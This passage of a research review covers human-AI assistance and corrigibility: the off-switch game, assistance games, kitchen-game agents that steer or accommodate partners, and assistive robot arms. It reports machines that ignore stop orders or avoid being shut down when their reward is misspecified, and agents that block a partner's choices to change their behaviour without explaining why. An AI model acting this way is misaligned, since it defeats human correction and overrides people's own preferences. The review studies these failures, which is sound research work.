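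They also propose a trial period to detect features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it infers, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should almost always have followed them. If the share it would have followed is well below 100%, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to choose for itself. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

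Suppose an agent's only feature is points per minute, with 20 for onions, 10 for tomatoes and 0 for standing idle. Onions are best if the partner values points, and standing idle is best if the partner dislikes them. No weight makes tomatoes the single best choice, so every order for tomatoes fails the test. If onions and tomatoes were the only choices, the agent could explain a tomato order by supposing that the partner dislikes points, and the test would miss the fault. It would also miss a side goal that the partner takes up after the tenth order.

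Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another error that a trial cannot detect. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming mistake makes the machine treat the two as the same action. The machine therefore predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test. When it later selects actions itself, it carries out the bad one every time.

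### Assistance games

Milli and colleagues' robot learns only from orders, whereas in an assistance game the human and the machine both act, and each can learn from or influence the other. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which both players receive the human's reward. The human knows the reward function at the start, while the machine has only a set of possible functions and a probability for each. At each step, both observe the situation, act, and see what the other did.

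The shared reward gives the machine a reason to learn what the person wants and gives the person a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person's best strategy often differs from what they would do alone. In one simulation, someone acting alone walks to one of two valuable spots and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the rest of the map. A person who wants to teach the robot visits both. A partner may therefore accept a lower reward on one move to convey a preference, and an agent that assumes people always act as if alone could mistake that move for an error.

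*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies deference in a very small assistance game. A robot considers an action that may help or harm a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

In the earlier example, a correction has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the partner is rational, the partner accepts only a helpful correction, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. This is the value of asking before subtracting anything lost by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational person never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks both help and harm are possible.

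The advantage of waiting shrinks when the partner makes mistakes. The table models the partner's answer as noisily rational. The values of β are small because the gains and losses are large numbers.

| β | Accepts a helpful correction | Accepts a harmful correction | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 5% | 5.6 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 35% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 52% | 43% | 1.6 |
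| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Acting at once is worth 2, so the agent should wait for all but the most erratic partners. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because it has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler's decision would add almost no information.

If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options:

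gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of agreeing rises, on average, with each extra unit of the action's value to them. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only to the extent that the person's answer depends on whether the action is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

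Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger reason to wait but produced less value for the person. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the true objective is not on the list

An agent's uncertainty protects its partner only if the agent considers that its correction might do harm. An agent that thinks a correction is worth either 10 or 5 is unsure how much it will help but certain that it will. If the partner refuses, the agent will therefore conclude that the refusal was a mistake. If the partner sometimes makes such mistakes, the agent expects to do better by making the correction without waiting for an answer. The correction's actual value to the partner may be −30, but the agent assigns that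 value no probability.

Carey works through a more serious case. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error that leads the machine to calculate the risky action's two possible values as 2 and 54. Both are greater than 1, so a machine with this error takes the risky action and ignores any order to stop, even though it is uncertain what the person wants.

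The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever the person orders. The theorem about the ideal robot does not apply because it assumes that the robot's probabilities for the reward are correct. A machine whose reward function has the wrong sign cannot learn the right one from orders, no matter how many it receives.

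Hard-coding the machine to obey a stop order raises the expected result to 0.9 if the person also orders the safe action at the start. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations in which the person would give the stop order. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. The equivalent in the kitchen would let the partner end a correction regardless of what the agent estimates the partner wants.

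### The state of the theory in 2026

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) find that a partner may be unable to correct an agent even when the true goal is on the agent's list of possible goals. They study a person and a robot who are building one of two block shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

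A person who wants the first shape will place their block at the side. A person who wants the second may start with either position, so an agent that assumes people ignore its reactions expects them to choose the side half the time. If b is the agent's initial probability for the first shape, seeing a block at the side raises it to

2b ÷ (1 + b)

When b is below one third, the result is below one half, even if the agent assumes that the person never errs. For example, a b of 0.25 rises only to 0.4. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts their own block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes the wrong shape, so the person has no move that can prevent it.

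The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that people choose their moves knowing it will interpret them. Someone who wants the second shape can make that clear by starting with the top, which is never right for the first shape. A block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and the robot can be certain of the goal after one move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible teamwork in every game where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't hurt the team's performance. The computation time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

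The signalling robot can do worse than the ordinary robot if people do not signal. Someone who wants the second shape and starts with the side half the time would get the wrong shape half the time. With b = 0.25, the signalling robot would succeed in 62.5% of games with such people, and the ordinary robot in 75%. The signalling robot's advantage is that a person who learns the convention can get either shape. Lazarski and Fisac exclude clearly poor moves from their analysis, so their method does not distinguish mistakes from unfamiliar goals.

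In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated assistance games, in which the person's preference may change every round. They provide the first efficient learning methods for these games with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the person and the AI together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round.

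They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. This computational limit applies even when the human and machine want the same thing. It describes the worst case, so a method may do much better in a particular kitchen.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular learning method too. More importantly for steering, it assumes the assistant sees the shared reward after every round. In the tomato kitchen, the agent would have to see how satisfied the partner was, including any pleasure in cooking tomatoes.

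### Shared goals and different beliefs

Some models assume that the AI already knows what the person wants. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, call their version the Helper-AI problem. The AI and the person have the same reward function but disagree about how the world works. The AI's beliefs are correct, and it knows exactly how the person's are wrong. It commits to a way of acting, and the person responds in the way that seems best to them.

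In one of their simulations, an AI drives a car on a motorway with several lanes. The person overestimates the risk of an accident and can override the AI at a cost. These invented numbers show the AI's problem, with an override cost of 3:

| Lane | True value | Value the person expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −5 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 |

If the AI takes the fast lane, the person loses 3 by moving to the slow one, and the pair ends up with 1. If it takes the middle lane, the person expects 4 − 3 = 1 from overriding and 2 from staying, so they leave the AI alone and the pair earns 8. The AI does better by choosing a lane the person will tolerate than by choosing the one that is truly best.

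The simulations gave similar results. An AI that allowed for the person's false beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed the person's beliefs were correct. When the penalty for overriding the AI was small, the second AI did worse than the person would have done in full control, because the person kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in a game about gathering food and maintaining a shelter.

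This model works well for a partner who has misread a price. But the two players share a reward by definition, so every disagreement counts as the person's error. A driver who wants the slow lane because a passenger feels sick would override the AI in the same way as a driver who overestimates the risk. The AI would steer both into the middle lane, and both would count as successes under the model.

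### Different goals and a useful assistant

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, make nearly the opposite assumption. Their algorithm may rank the options differently from the person, yet the person can still benefit from it. The algorithm acts as a curator, selecting a few options and leaving the final choice to the person. The person has true preferences but sometimes misjudges which option best satisfies them.

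In their example, Alice can take one of three routes, and only the first has any value to her. When she chooses alone, she picks the first route 90% of the time, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. A curator with the same ranking as Alice would show her the first and second routes, so she would still be wrong 10% of the time. A curator that wrongly ranks the third route above the second would show her the first and third, which she never confuses, so she would always pick the first.

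Song and colleagues prove that when only one option has value to a person, the best curator ranks that option first and all the others in reverse order. This curator fills the list with options that the person is unlikely to choose by mistake. The worst curator puts the valuable option last. More generally, a curator helps if it reverses the order of two options that the person values least, but does harm if it moves the person's favourite below a less valuable option.

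Disagreement is also harmful when the options it affects are almost as good as the favourite, or when the person is very error-prone. Someone who chooses almost at random from the list will often pick one of the other options, so it matters how good those are.

Unlike Dimitrakakis and colleagues' driver, Alice can gain from an assistant that does not share her preferences, but the benefit depends on the assistant knowing which option she likes best. Suppose some drivers prefer the second route because it passes a bakery, and they too choose correctly 90% of the time when alone. The curator that hides this route raises Alice's success rate from 90% to 100% but lowers theirs from 90% to zero.

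The correction threshold applies here as well. Hiding the second route raises the payoff by 0.1 for each driver like Alice and lowers it by 0.9 for each bakery customer, so it raises the average only if more than 90% of drivers are like Alice. Song and colleagues point out that maximising the average can harm a minority, as it would the bakery customers here, and also study curators that must leave every type of user better off. In some cases, only a curator that varies its selection at random can do this, because it occasionally shows each group the option it wants.

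## Experiments in cooperative video games

In 2023, two research teams trained agents for the kitchen game. In both studies, a partner might keep using the ingredient that earned fewer points. Hong and colleagues treated this as poor play and trained an agent to change it, while Yu and colleagues treated it as a preference and trained an agent to work with it.

| | The agent that steers | The agent that accommodates |
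|---|---|---|
| Partner's lower-scoring choice | Onions, because tomato soup pays double | Tomatoes, because they are far away |
| Researchers' explanation | Bias or missing knowledge | A preference that the score leaves out |
| Agent's response | Block the onions until the partner turns to tomatoes | Help finish the tomato soup |
| Training material | Recordings of people | Simulated partners with hidden rewards |
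| What the agent maximises | The task reward | The task reward |

### Learning to steer from recordings

Hong and colleagues trained their agent on recorded games, without letting it practise on people. They recorded 20 games played by pairs who followed the standard rule, and another five in which one player had the secret side task of moving ingredients to the counters. Each game lasted 1,200 time steps. The agent learned from the recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward will follow an action without trying it.

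This method can combine parts of different recorded games. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it on a counter. In another, a player picks up a nearby plate and serves the soup. From these, the program can estimate that setting a plate down near the partner will lead to a served soup. The researchers checked that nobody in the recordings had used this tactic. They also lowered the program's estimates for actions outside the recorded play so that it would not overrate moves with little evidence behind them.

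The researchers could reuse the recordings for a new task by recalculating the points. In one task, a soup earned double points if the human partner delivered it, and the agent learned to place plates near the partner. In another, a soup earned double points if it contained only tomatoes. The recalculation also removed the reward for the secret side task, so in the new data, a player who had carried onions to the counters as instructed earned points only for soup.

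Ten people played 30 games of 400 steps with each agent in each kitchen. Under both the standard rule and the new ones, the steering agent scored higher on average than agents that imitated the recordings and an agent trained in simulation with a varied set of partners.

In a second experiment, the agent also tracked its partner's strategy. The researchers recorded 20 more games in each of two kitchens where players can block each other. One player in each pair knew that tomato soup paid double, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The researchers trained a neural network to summarise the last four situations in eight numbers that predicted the partner's next move. With this summary, the agent could tell when to block the onions and when to return to its own work.

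When the same 10 people played with this agent, it scored higher than versions without a separate model of the partner's strategy. It earned roughly 50% more points than the version that considered only the current state of the game, according to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*.

Hong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the gain came from changes in what people did. When they replaced the person with a script that always picked up onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the better agent's advantage depended on a partner who could change. Teams also scored far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This evidence is weaker, because every game starts with empty pots and few soups can be ready early with any agent.

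### The same game under two rules

Even if the agent changed people's behaviour, it may not have helped them. That depends partly on what those people knew about the doubled reward. Hong and colleagues describe what they told the recorded players, but not what they told the 10 people who tested the agents. They write that someone who plays by the standard rule will do badly under the new one, which suggests they expected at least some testers to play by the standard rule.

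| What a tester might have known | What cooking onions would mean | What blocking the onions would do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the standard rule | Sensible play under the rule they had | Raise a score they did not know about |
| That some information was missing | A reasonable first guess | Give them a clue |
| That tomato soup paid double | An oversight, or a taste for onions | Correct the oversight, or override the taste |

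A tester in the first row who wanted points would probably have been glad to hear about the bonus, and the researchers could have told them about it. Blocking the onions changes what a person does without explaining why.

An invented example shows how the team score can rise while the partner ends up worse off. Without steering, a pair serves four onion soups and two tomato soups. With steering, the pair serves five soups, all tomato. The total falls by one because blocking takes time. Each of the three rows below shows a different way to value these two games.

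| Way of valuing the game | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward: onion 20, tomato 40 | 160 | 200 | +40 |
| Standard rule: every soup 20 | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| Agent's reward plus 30 points of enjoyment per onion soup | 280 | 200 | −80 |

An experimenter who reports only the first row will count this as a success for every partner. Also reporting the number of soups would reveal a loss under the standard rule, but not the lost enjoyment, which the game does not record.

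Another experiment could separate some of these cases by telling half the testers about the bonus and pairing every tester with an agent that does not steer. If the informed testers switched to tomatoes and the others did not, the onion cooks had mostly lacked information, and the steering agent would have been correcting a real error. If many informed testers still cooked onions, the researchers would have to find out why before counting a switch to tomatoes as an improvement. It would also help to ask testers afterwards whether they would want the same agent again, although seeing a high score might influence their answers.

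Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword" because an agent that knows more than its partner can coach them, but can also do harm if it has the wrong objective. Their example of the harm is recommender systems, which have led people to waste time on social media and have contributed to polarisation.

### Training with partners who have hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues started from a failure of earlier methods that train an agent to play with a pool of simulated partners. The partners differ in skill and habits, but each one learned by maximising the task reward. In the researchers' Distant Tomato kitchen, a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing. With one of the earlier methods, fictitious co-play, every partner in the pool ended up cooking only onion soup, so the final agent never trained with a partner that made tomato soup. When its partner later started a tomato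 soup, the agent ruined it by adding an onion.

Their alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some of the simulated partners rewards of their own:

1. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup.
2. The program draws a random weight for each event. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 to the partner, and putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. The partner may or may not also care about the task reward.
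3. The program trains this partner to maximise its hidden reward, together with an agent that maximises the task reward.
4. After 36 such runs, the program keeps 18 partners that differ most in how often each event happens. The researchers add 18 ordinary partners at various levels of skill.
5. The final agent trains with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36. It cannot see their rewards, so it has to work out from their moves how to play with them.

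The method relies on a lemma that, for any fixed partner policy, some hidden reward makes that policy the partner's best one. To prove this, Yu and colleagues start with the partner's policy and let the agent play its best response under the task reward. They then treat the agent as part of the kitchen environment, which leaves only the partner's reward to find.

Their definition of best play includes a bonus for varied choices. Under this definition, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, as it does under noisy rationality. The researchers can therefore work backwards from the probabilities to the values:

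value of action A − value of action B = ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) ÷ β

Suppose β is 1 and a partner takes tomatoes 90% of the time and onions 10% of the time. Tomatoes must then be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than onions. If the partner took them equally often, they would have the same value. These values also include later rewards, so the last step is to subtract the value of the next situation, leaving the reward for the action itself.

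As the general impossibility theorem implies, a partner who has misread the price gets the same 2.2 as one who likes tomatoes. The lemma also covers only people with a fixed policy, so it does not apply to someone who learns the true price halfway through the game and changes tactics.

The lemma also does not guarantee that a random search over a short list of events will find the right reward. For instance, no sum of these events can express the goal of making a whole soup without help, because the events do not record who did the earlier steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs knowledge of the task to choose suitable events.

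### Results with tomato cooks

The researchers first tested their agent with scripted partners. One always tried to put tomatoes in the pots, and another did this half the time and delivered soup the other half. The table gives the average points per game in Distant Tomato.

| Scripted partner | Hidden-reward agent | Three rival agents |
|---|---|---|
| Always places tomatoes | 277.9 | 15.6 to 23.3 |
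| Places tomatoes and delivers soup | 234.6 | 164.8 to 180.4 |

With the first partner, the hidden-reward agent's team served about 14 soups per game, and each rival's team served about one. The gap shows how badly an agent can fail if its training never included a tomato cook. It is weaker evidence about how the hidden-reward agent handles unexpected preferences, because the designers had prepared for this one. In the random search, a partner could value picking up a tomato only at 0, 10 or 20, so many training partners were bound to favour tomatoes.

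Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers began with free play, in which they could try out any behaviour, and ranked the four agents. They then played 24 games in which they were told to score as high as they could. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had disliked playing with agents so fast that the human's contribution hardly mattered.

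The next table shows results from the scored games in Distant Tomato. A wrong placement means the agent spoiled a pot that contained tomatoes, and a correct placement means it added another tomato. Both counts are averages. The two scores are for the agent's two starting positions.

| Agent | Wrong placements | Correct placements | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-reward | 0.21 | 1.41 | 331.6 and 305.9 |
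| Fictitious co-play | 0.37 | 0 | 351.3 and 320.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.41 | 0 | 341.9 and 313.9 |
| Trajectory diversity | 0.38 | 0 | 327.1 and 316.0 |

Participants commonly called the hidden-reward agent the best partner in this kitchen, although fictitious co-play had the highest average score. Scores varied between games, with standard deviations of about 60 to 80 points, so the differences between the agents' averages may be due to chance. Even so, the scores alone gave no reason to pick the agent that participants liked best.

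In other kitchens, people's opinions matched the scores. In Many Orders, which has three recipes and three pots, the hidden-reward agent's teams averaged about 380 points, compared with 312 to 334 for teams with the other agents. Most participants noticed that it used the middle pot, which the other agents neglected. But in Coordination Ring, a small kitchen with one recipe, people ranked the maximum entropy agent first.

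For the scored games in Distant Tomato, the researchers asked everyone to score as high as possible, so a person who cooked tomatoes was either ignoring the instruction or misjudging which soup would score more. A beginner could easily make that mistake, because tomato soup cooks in 10 steps and onion soup in 20, and the extra walking for tomatoes is less obvious than the difference in cooking time. Some of the 1.41 correct placements may therefore have helped people carry out a plan they would have dropped if they had understood it. The study treats this help as a success, but if those people were trying to score high, it was a missed chance to correct them.

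### Accommodating a preference without valuing it

The hidden-reward agent maximises the task reward. It helps with tomato soup only because that scores best with a partner who will cook tomatoes anyway. If blocking the tomato crate raised the score, it would be rewarded for doing that instead.

Suppose helping a partner cook tomatoes earns 240 points. Blocking the tomato crate earns 300 if the partner gives way and cooks onions, but only 150 if they keep trying to reach the tomatoes. An agent that maximises the score should block when the chance of the partner giving way is greater than (240 − 150) ÷ (300 − 150), or 0.6. How much the partner likes tomatoes affects this decision only if it makes them less likely to give way. The agent is therefore more likely to block an easy-going partner who would dislike switching but wouldn't resist than a stubborn one who hardly cares.

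The simulated partners gave the agent little opportunity to learn such tactics. They reacted only to the current state of the kitchen, so none could learn to avoid the tomatoes after several blocked attempts. The people in Hong and colleagues' recordings could adapt in this way, and Hong's steering agent learned from those recordings. Both agents maximise the task reward, so they may behave differently mainly because they trained with different partners.

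Yu and colleagues also used small extra rewards to speed up training. These shrank to zero by the end of training in most kitchens, but only to half their original size in Distant Tomato. Before shrinking, the rewards there gave an agent 10 points for fetching a tomato that an unfinished tomato soup needed and 5 for adding it correctly, but deducted 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. This encouraged the agent to finish tomato soups but discouraged it from starting them. The rival agents trained with the same extra rewards, but probably collected few of them because their training partners mostly cooked onions. Yu and colleagues' success with tomato cooks is therefore partly due to their decision to reward agents for finishing a partner's tomato soup.

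### Rewarding an agent for a player's own goals

A designer can make an agent value a partner's side goals by adding them to its reward. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried this in Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals they wanted to achieve. More players chose a high MVP score, which rates individual performance, than chose winning. The other popular goals were taking part in team fights, having highlight moments such as defeating several opponents in quick succession, and collecting resources.

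The simplest approach is to reward the agent whenever its human partner makes progress towards their own goals. In simulations, an agent rewarded this way followed its partner around for the whole game, and its team won far less often. The researchers concluded that the agent was receiving rewards for things the partner would have achieved alone.

They therefore paid it only for the difference it made:

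gain = partner's progress with the new agent − partner's expected progress with the ordinary agent

If a player usually makes 8 points of progress and the agent's protection raises this to 10, the gain is 2. The gain is zero if the agent follows the player around and the total stays at 8. The agent's training combined this gain with its original reward for winning and playing well.

The 30 players, half ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. In each match, one person and four agents faced the same opposing team, and the person did not know which kind of agent was on their team. Ratings ran from 1 to 5.

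| Measure | Top 1%: ordinary agent | Top 1%: new agent | Top 30%: ordinary agent | Top 30%: new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlight moments per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Rating of the gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

With the new agent, the weaker group had higher MVP scores than the stronger group had with the ordinary one. Both groups enjoyed the game more with the new agent, despite winning less often. If each player had the two kinds of agent equally often, the stronger group won 78 of 150 matches with the ordinary agent and 70 of 150 with the new one, while the weaker group won 51 and 45. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size. However, the new agent also won slightly less often in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the drop in win rate is probably real.

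Players had instructions to win as often as possible and earned $5 per match plus $2 per win. The drop in wins would have reduced their pay by about 11 cents per match in the stronger group and 8 cents in the weaker one. Their ratings suggest that they valued the help more than the lost pay. They were also told in the instructions that the agents would help with individual goals, which may have led them to judge the agents by that standard.

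Gao and colleagues gave every player help with the four most popular goals apart from winning, without trying to find out what each player wanted. A player who cares only about winning would get the same help and lose matches because of it. Counting votes also shows how many people want something, but not how much they would give up for it. The researchers propose a setting that makes the agent support individual goals only when its team is likely enough to win, and suggest adjusting it to the player's preference.

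The player's teammates were all agents, so winning less often did not harm anyone else on the team. With human teammates, an agent that helped one player collect highlights could make the others lose a match they wanted to win.

### Choosing a partner who scores less

A person may also have preferences about how to share the work. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 287 people in a game where a person and an agent each steer a square around a circular field to catch moving targets. Targets are worth different numbers of points, and each disappears once either player catches it. The person clicks on a target to choose it, so the agent can know exactly where they are heading.

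The researchers wrote five agents. Each participant played three-minute rounds with two of them under one limit on the number of targets, chose the partner they preferred, and then did the same under the other limit. Each percentage is how often participants chose that agent over the other one they had played with.

| Agent | How it behaves | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
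|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans for the most points and disregards the person's clicks | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's target alone, and any others on their path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Does the same and stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Behaves like Omit but pauses about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Behaves like Omit but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

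With few targets, the Ignorant agent's teams scored highest on average, closely followed by the Omit agent's teams. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to be reliable. In direct comparisons, 82% of people preferred Omit to Ignorant with few targets and 71% with many. Leaving people's targets alone lowered the team score very little, if at all, and made the agent much more popular.

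Mayer and colleagues looked for measurements that predicted which agent people chose. People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded being far behind the agent more than being far ahead. Neither the person's score nor the agent's score reliably predicted the choice by itself. When there were few targets, people also avoided agents that often took a target the person had already clicked. Measurements from the game predicted 62% of choices correctly, while people's questionnaire answers predicted more than 80%.

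These choices show that people wanted something from the partnership besides points, but not that anyone had a hidden objective within the game, such as catching only certain targets. Participants received $5 for the session, so choosing a lower-scoring partner apparently didn't reduce their pay. A person whose pay depended on the team score might have put up with the Ignorant agent.

The Omit agent also leaves alone any target the person clicks, even one that will leave the field before the person can reach it. The team may then lose points that the agent could have collected. A better partner would defer to a click only while the person could still catch the target. It could calculate this from both players' speeds and the target's path, which are known. A kitchen agent cannot calculate in the same way whether a recipe suits its partner.

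### Later work with hidden rewards

More recent research has used hidden rewards to train agents that adapt faster. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) started with 36 simulated partners built as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. For each partner, they trained a best teammate, an agent that earns the highest task reward possible with that partner. They then used recordings of these pairs to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Given the last five games with a new partner, the transformer predicts what that partner's best teammate would do next.

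The researchers compared this agent with three others in a study with 36 people. Each person played eight rounds in a row with each agent in the Coordination Ring kitchen.

| Agent | Average score | Participants who chose it as the best partner |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 18 |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation of best teammates | 51.0 | 5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 40.5 | 5 |

In this kitchen, the score and people's preferences largely agreed. Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored lowest. This is less surprising given that Yu and colleagues' participants had also preferred the maximum entropy agent here. The kitchen has only one recipe, so an agent gains nothing from knowing how to help with another.

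Wang and colleagues also tested sudden changes in a partner's preferences by switching between simulated partners, such as one that dislikes standing still and one that avoids picking up dishes. The agent needed between one and six games to play as well with the new partner as it would have without the switch. If a partner avoids dishes, the agent can fetch them itself. This would suit a person who dislikes the job or cannot reach the dishes, but it would not correct a person who avoids them because they wrongly believe that a soup does not need a dish.

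The best teammates in CooT's training data maximise the task reward, so CooT also learns to score as many points as a partner's preferences allow. The main measure for simulated partners also uses the task reward. It divides the agent's score by the score of the best teammate for that partner, so a result of 1 means that the agent did equally well. Averaged over five kitchens, CooT reached 0.57 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play 0.44. The measure excludes any partner whose best teammate scores zero, to avoid dividing by zero. This removes the partners whose preferences conflict most with the score, such as one that would rather cover every counter with onions than let anyone serve a soup.

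The researchers chose the simulated partners' hidden rewards, so they could measure how much of its own reward each partner obtained as well as the task score. Experiments with people do not allow this check. Suppose one agent earns 100 points while its partner gets 10 units of hidden reward, and another earns 90 points while the same partner gets 50. The first agent has the higher task score, but with the second, the partner gets five times as much hidden reward and the task score is only 10 points lower.

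## Experiments with robots that share control with a person

People with limited use of their hands can operate a robot arm with a joystick, but guiding every movement is slow and tiring. Many assistive arms therefore add their own movements to the user's, which is called shared autonomy. If the arm infers the wrong goal, it pulls the gripper away from what the user is reaching for. Experimenters usually assign the target in these studies, so they can check whether the help served the person's goal. This is rarely possible when people play the kitchen game.

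### Inferring a goal and blending the motion

In the usual design, the robot starts with a list of possible goals, such as a bottle and a bowl. It calculates how probable the user's joystick movements would be for each goal, normally assuming that the user is noisily rational, and updates each goal's probability by Bayes' rule. Many systems then help with the most likely goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) instead treats the goal as uncertain throughout and plans using the probabilities of all the goals.

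The robot then blends its own movement with the user's command:

movement = s × user's command + (1 − s) × robot's movement

Here s is the user's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose the user pushes the arm left at 10 cm per second while the robot tries to move it right at the same speed. If s is 0.5, the arm stands still. If s is 0.2, it moves right at 6 cm per second, against the user's command.

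In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from a user study that no single value of s suits every case. The right share depends on how confident the robot is in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

### Certainty about a goal that does not fit

Now suppose the user wants a cup that is not on the list. The movements they make have a likelihood of one in a million if the goal is the bottle and one in a billion if it is the bowl. An ordinary reach for either object would have a likelihood of about one in ten, so neither goal fits. But Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1:

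P(bottle) = 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999

The robot now assigns a 99.9% probability to the user wanting the bottle. If the user keeps pushing towards the cup, that probability will rise further, as long as the bottle remains the less bad explanation.

The designer could add an entry for "something else". If that entry gave the movements a likelihood of one in ten thousand, the robot would assign a 99% probability to the user wanting something else. This likelihood is hard to choose because it depends on how people move when they want things the designer hasn't thought of.

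Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) describe this failure in *SARI*. When a user guides a current assistive arm towards a fridge door that it has no information about, the arm treats this as a mistake and steers the user towards a task it knows. In the researchers' laboratory, a user tried to open a drawer with an arm whose list of possible targets contained only a notepad and some tape. The notepad was next to the drawer, and the arm gradually settled on the notepad as the target. The user kept pushing towards the drawer and the arm kept resisting, so the drawer stayed shut. This single example does not show how often such deadlocks occur.

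### Returning control when the fit is poor

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA). It estimates which listed goal best explains the user's movements and how well that goal explains them. How well the goal fits is measured by the rationality parameter β, which earlier systems typically fixed at 1.

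Each goal has a cost function, such as the total distance from the target over the whole movement. The robot first calculates an excess cost for each goal. This is the cost so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from the current position, minus the lowest possible cost from the start. For example, if the cost so far is 20, finishing will add at least 13, and the lowest possible cost from the start was 30, the excess is 3.

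Under noisy rationality, the likelihood of the movements is roughly proportional to

β^(tk ÷ 2) × exp(−β × excess cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of directions in which the user controls the arm. The first factor favours a high β, and the second penalises a high β more heavily as the excess grows. The likelihood is greatest when

β = tk ÷ (2 × excess cost)

The robot then sets the user's share of control to 1 ÷ β, or to 1 if β is below 1. The table shows the result after ten time steps with three directions of control.

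| Excess cost | β | User's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1 |

With an excess of 3, the user is close to the best path for a listed goal, so the robot has most of the control. With an excess of 30, even the best-fitting goal explains the movements badly, and the user has full control. The cut-off depends on how the designer scales the costs. Doubling every cost would halve β, so the robot would give up control sooner.

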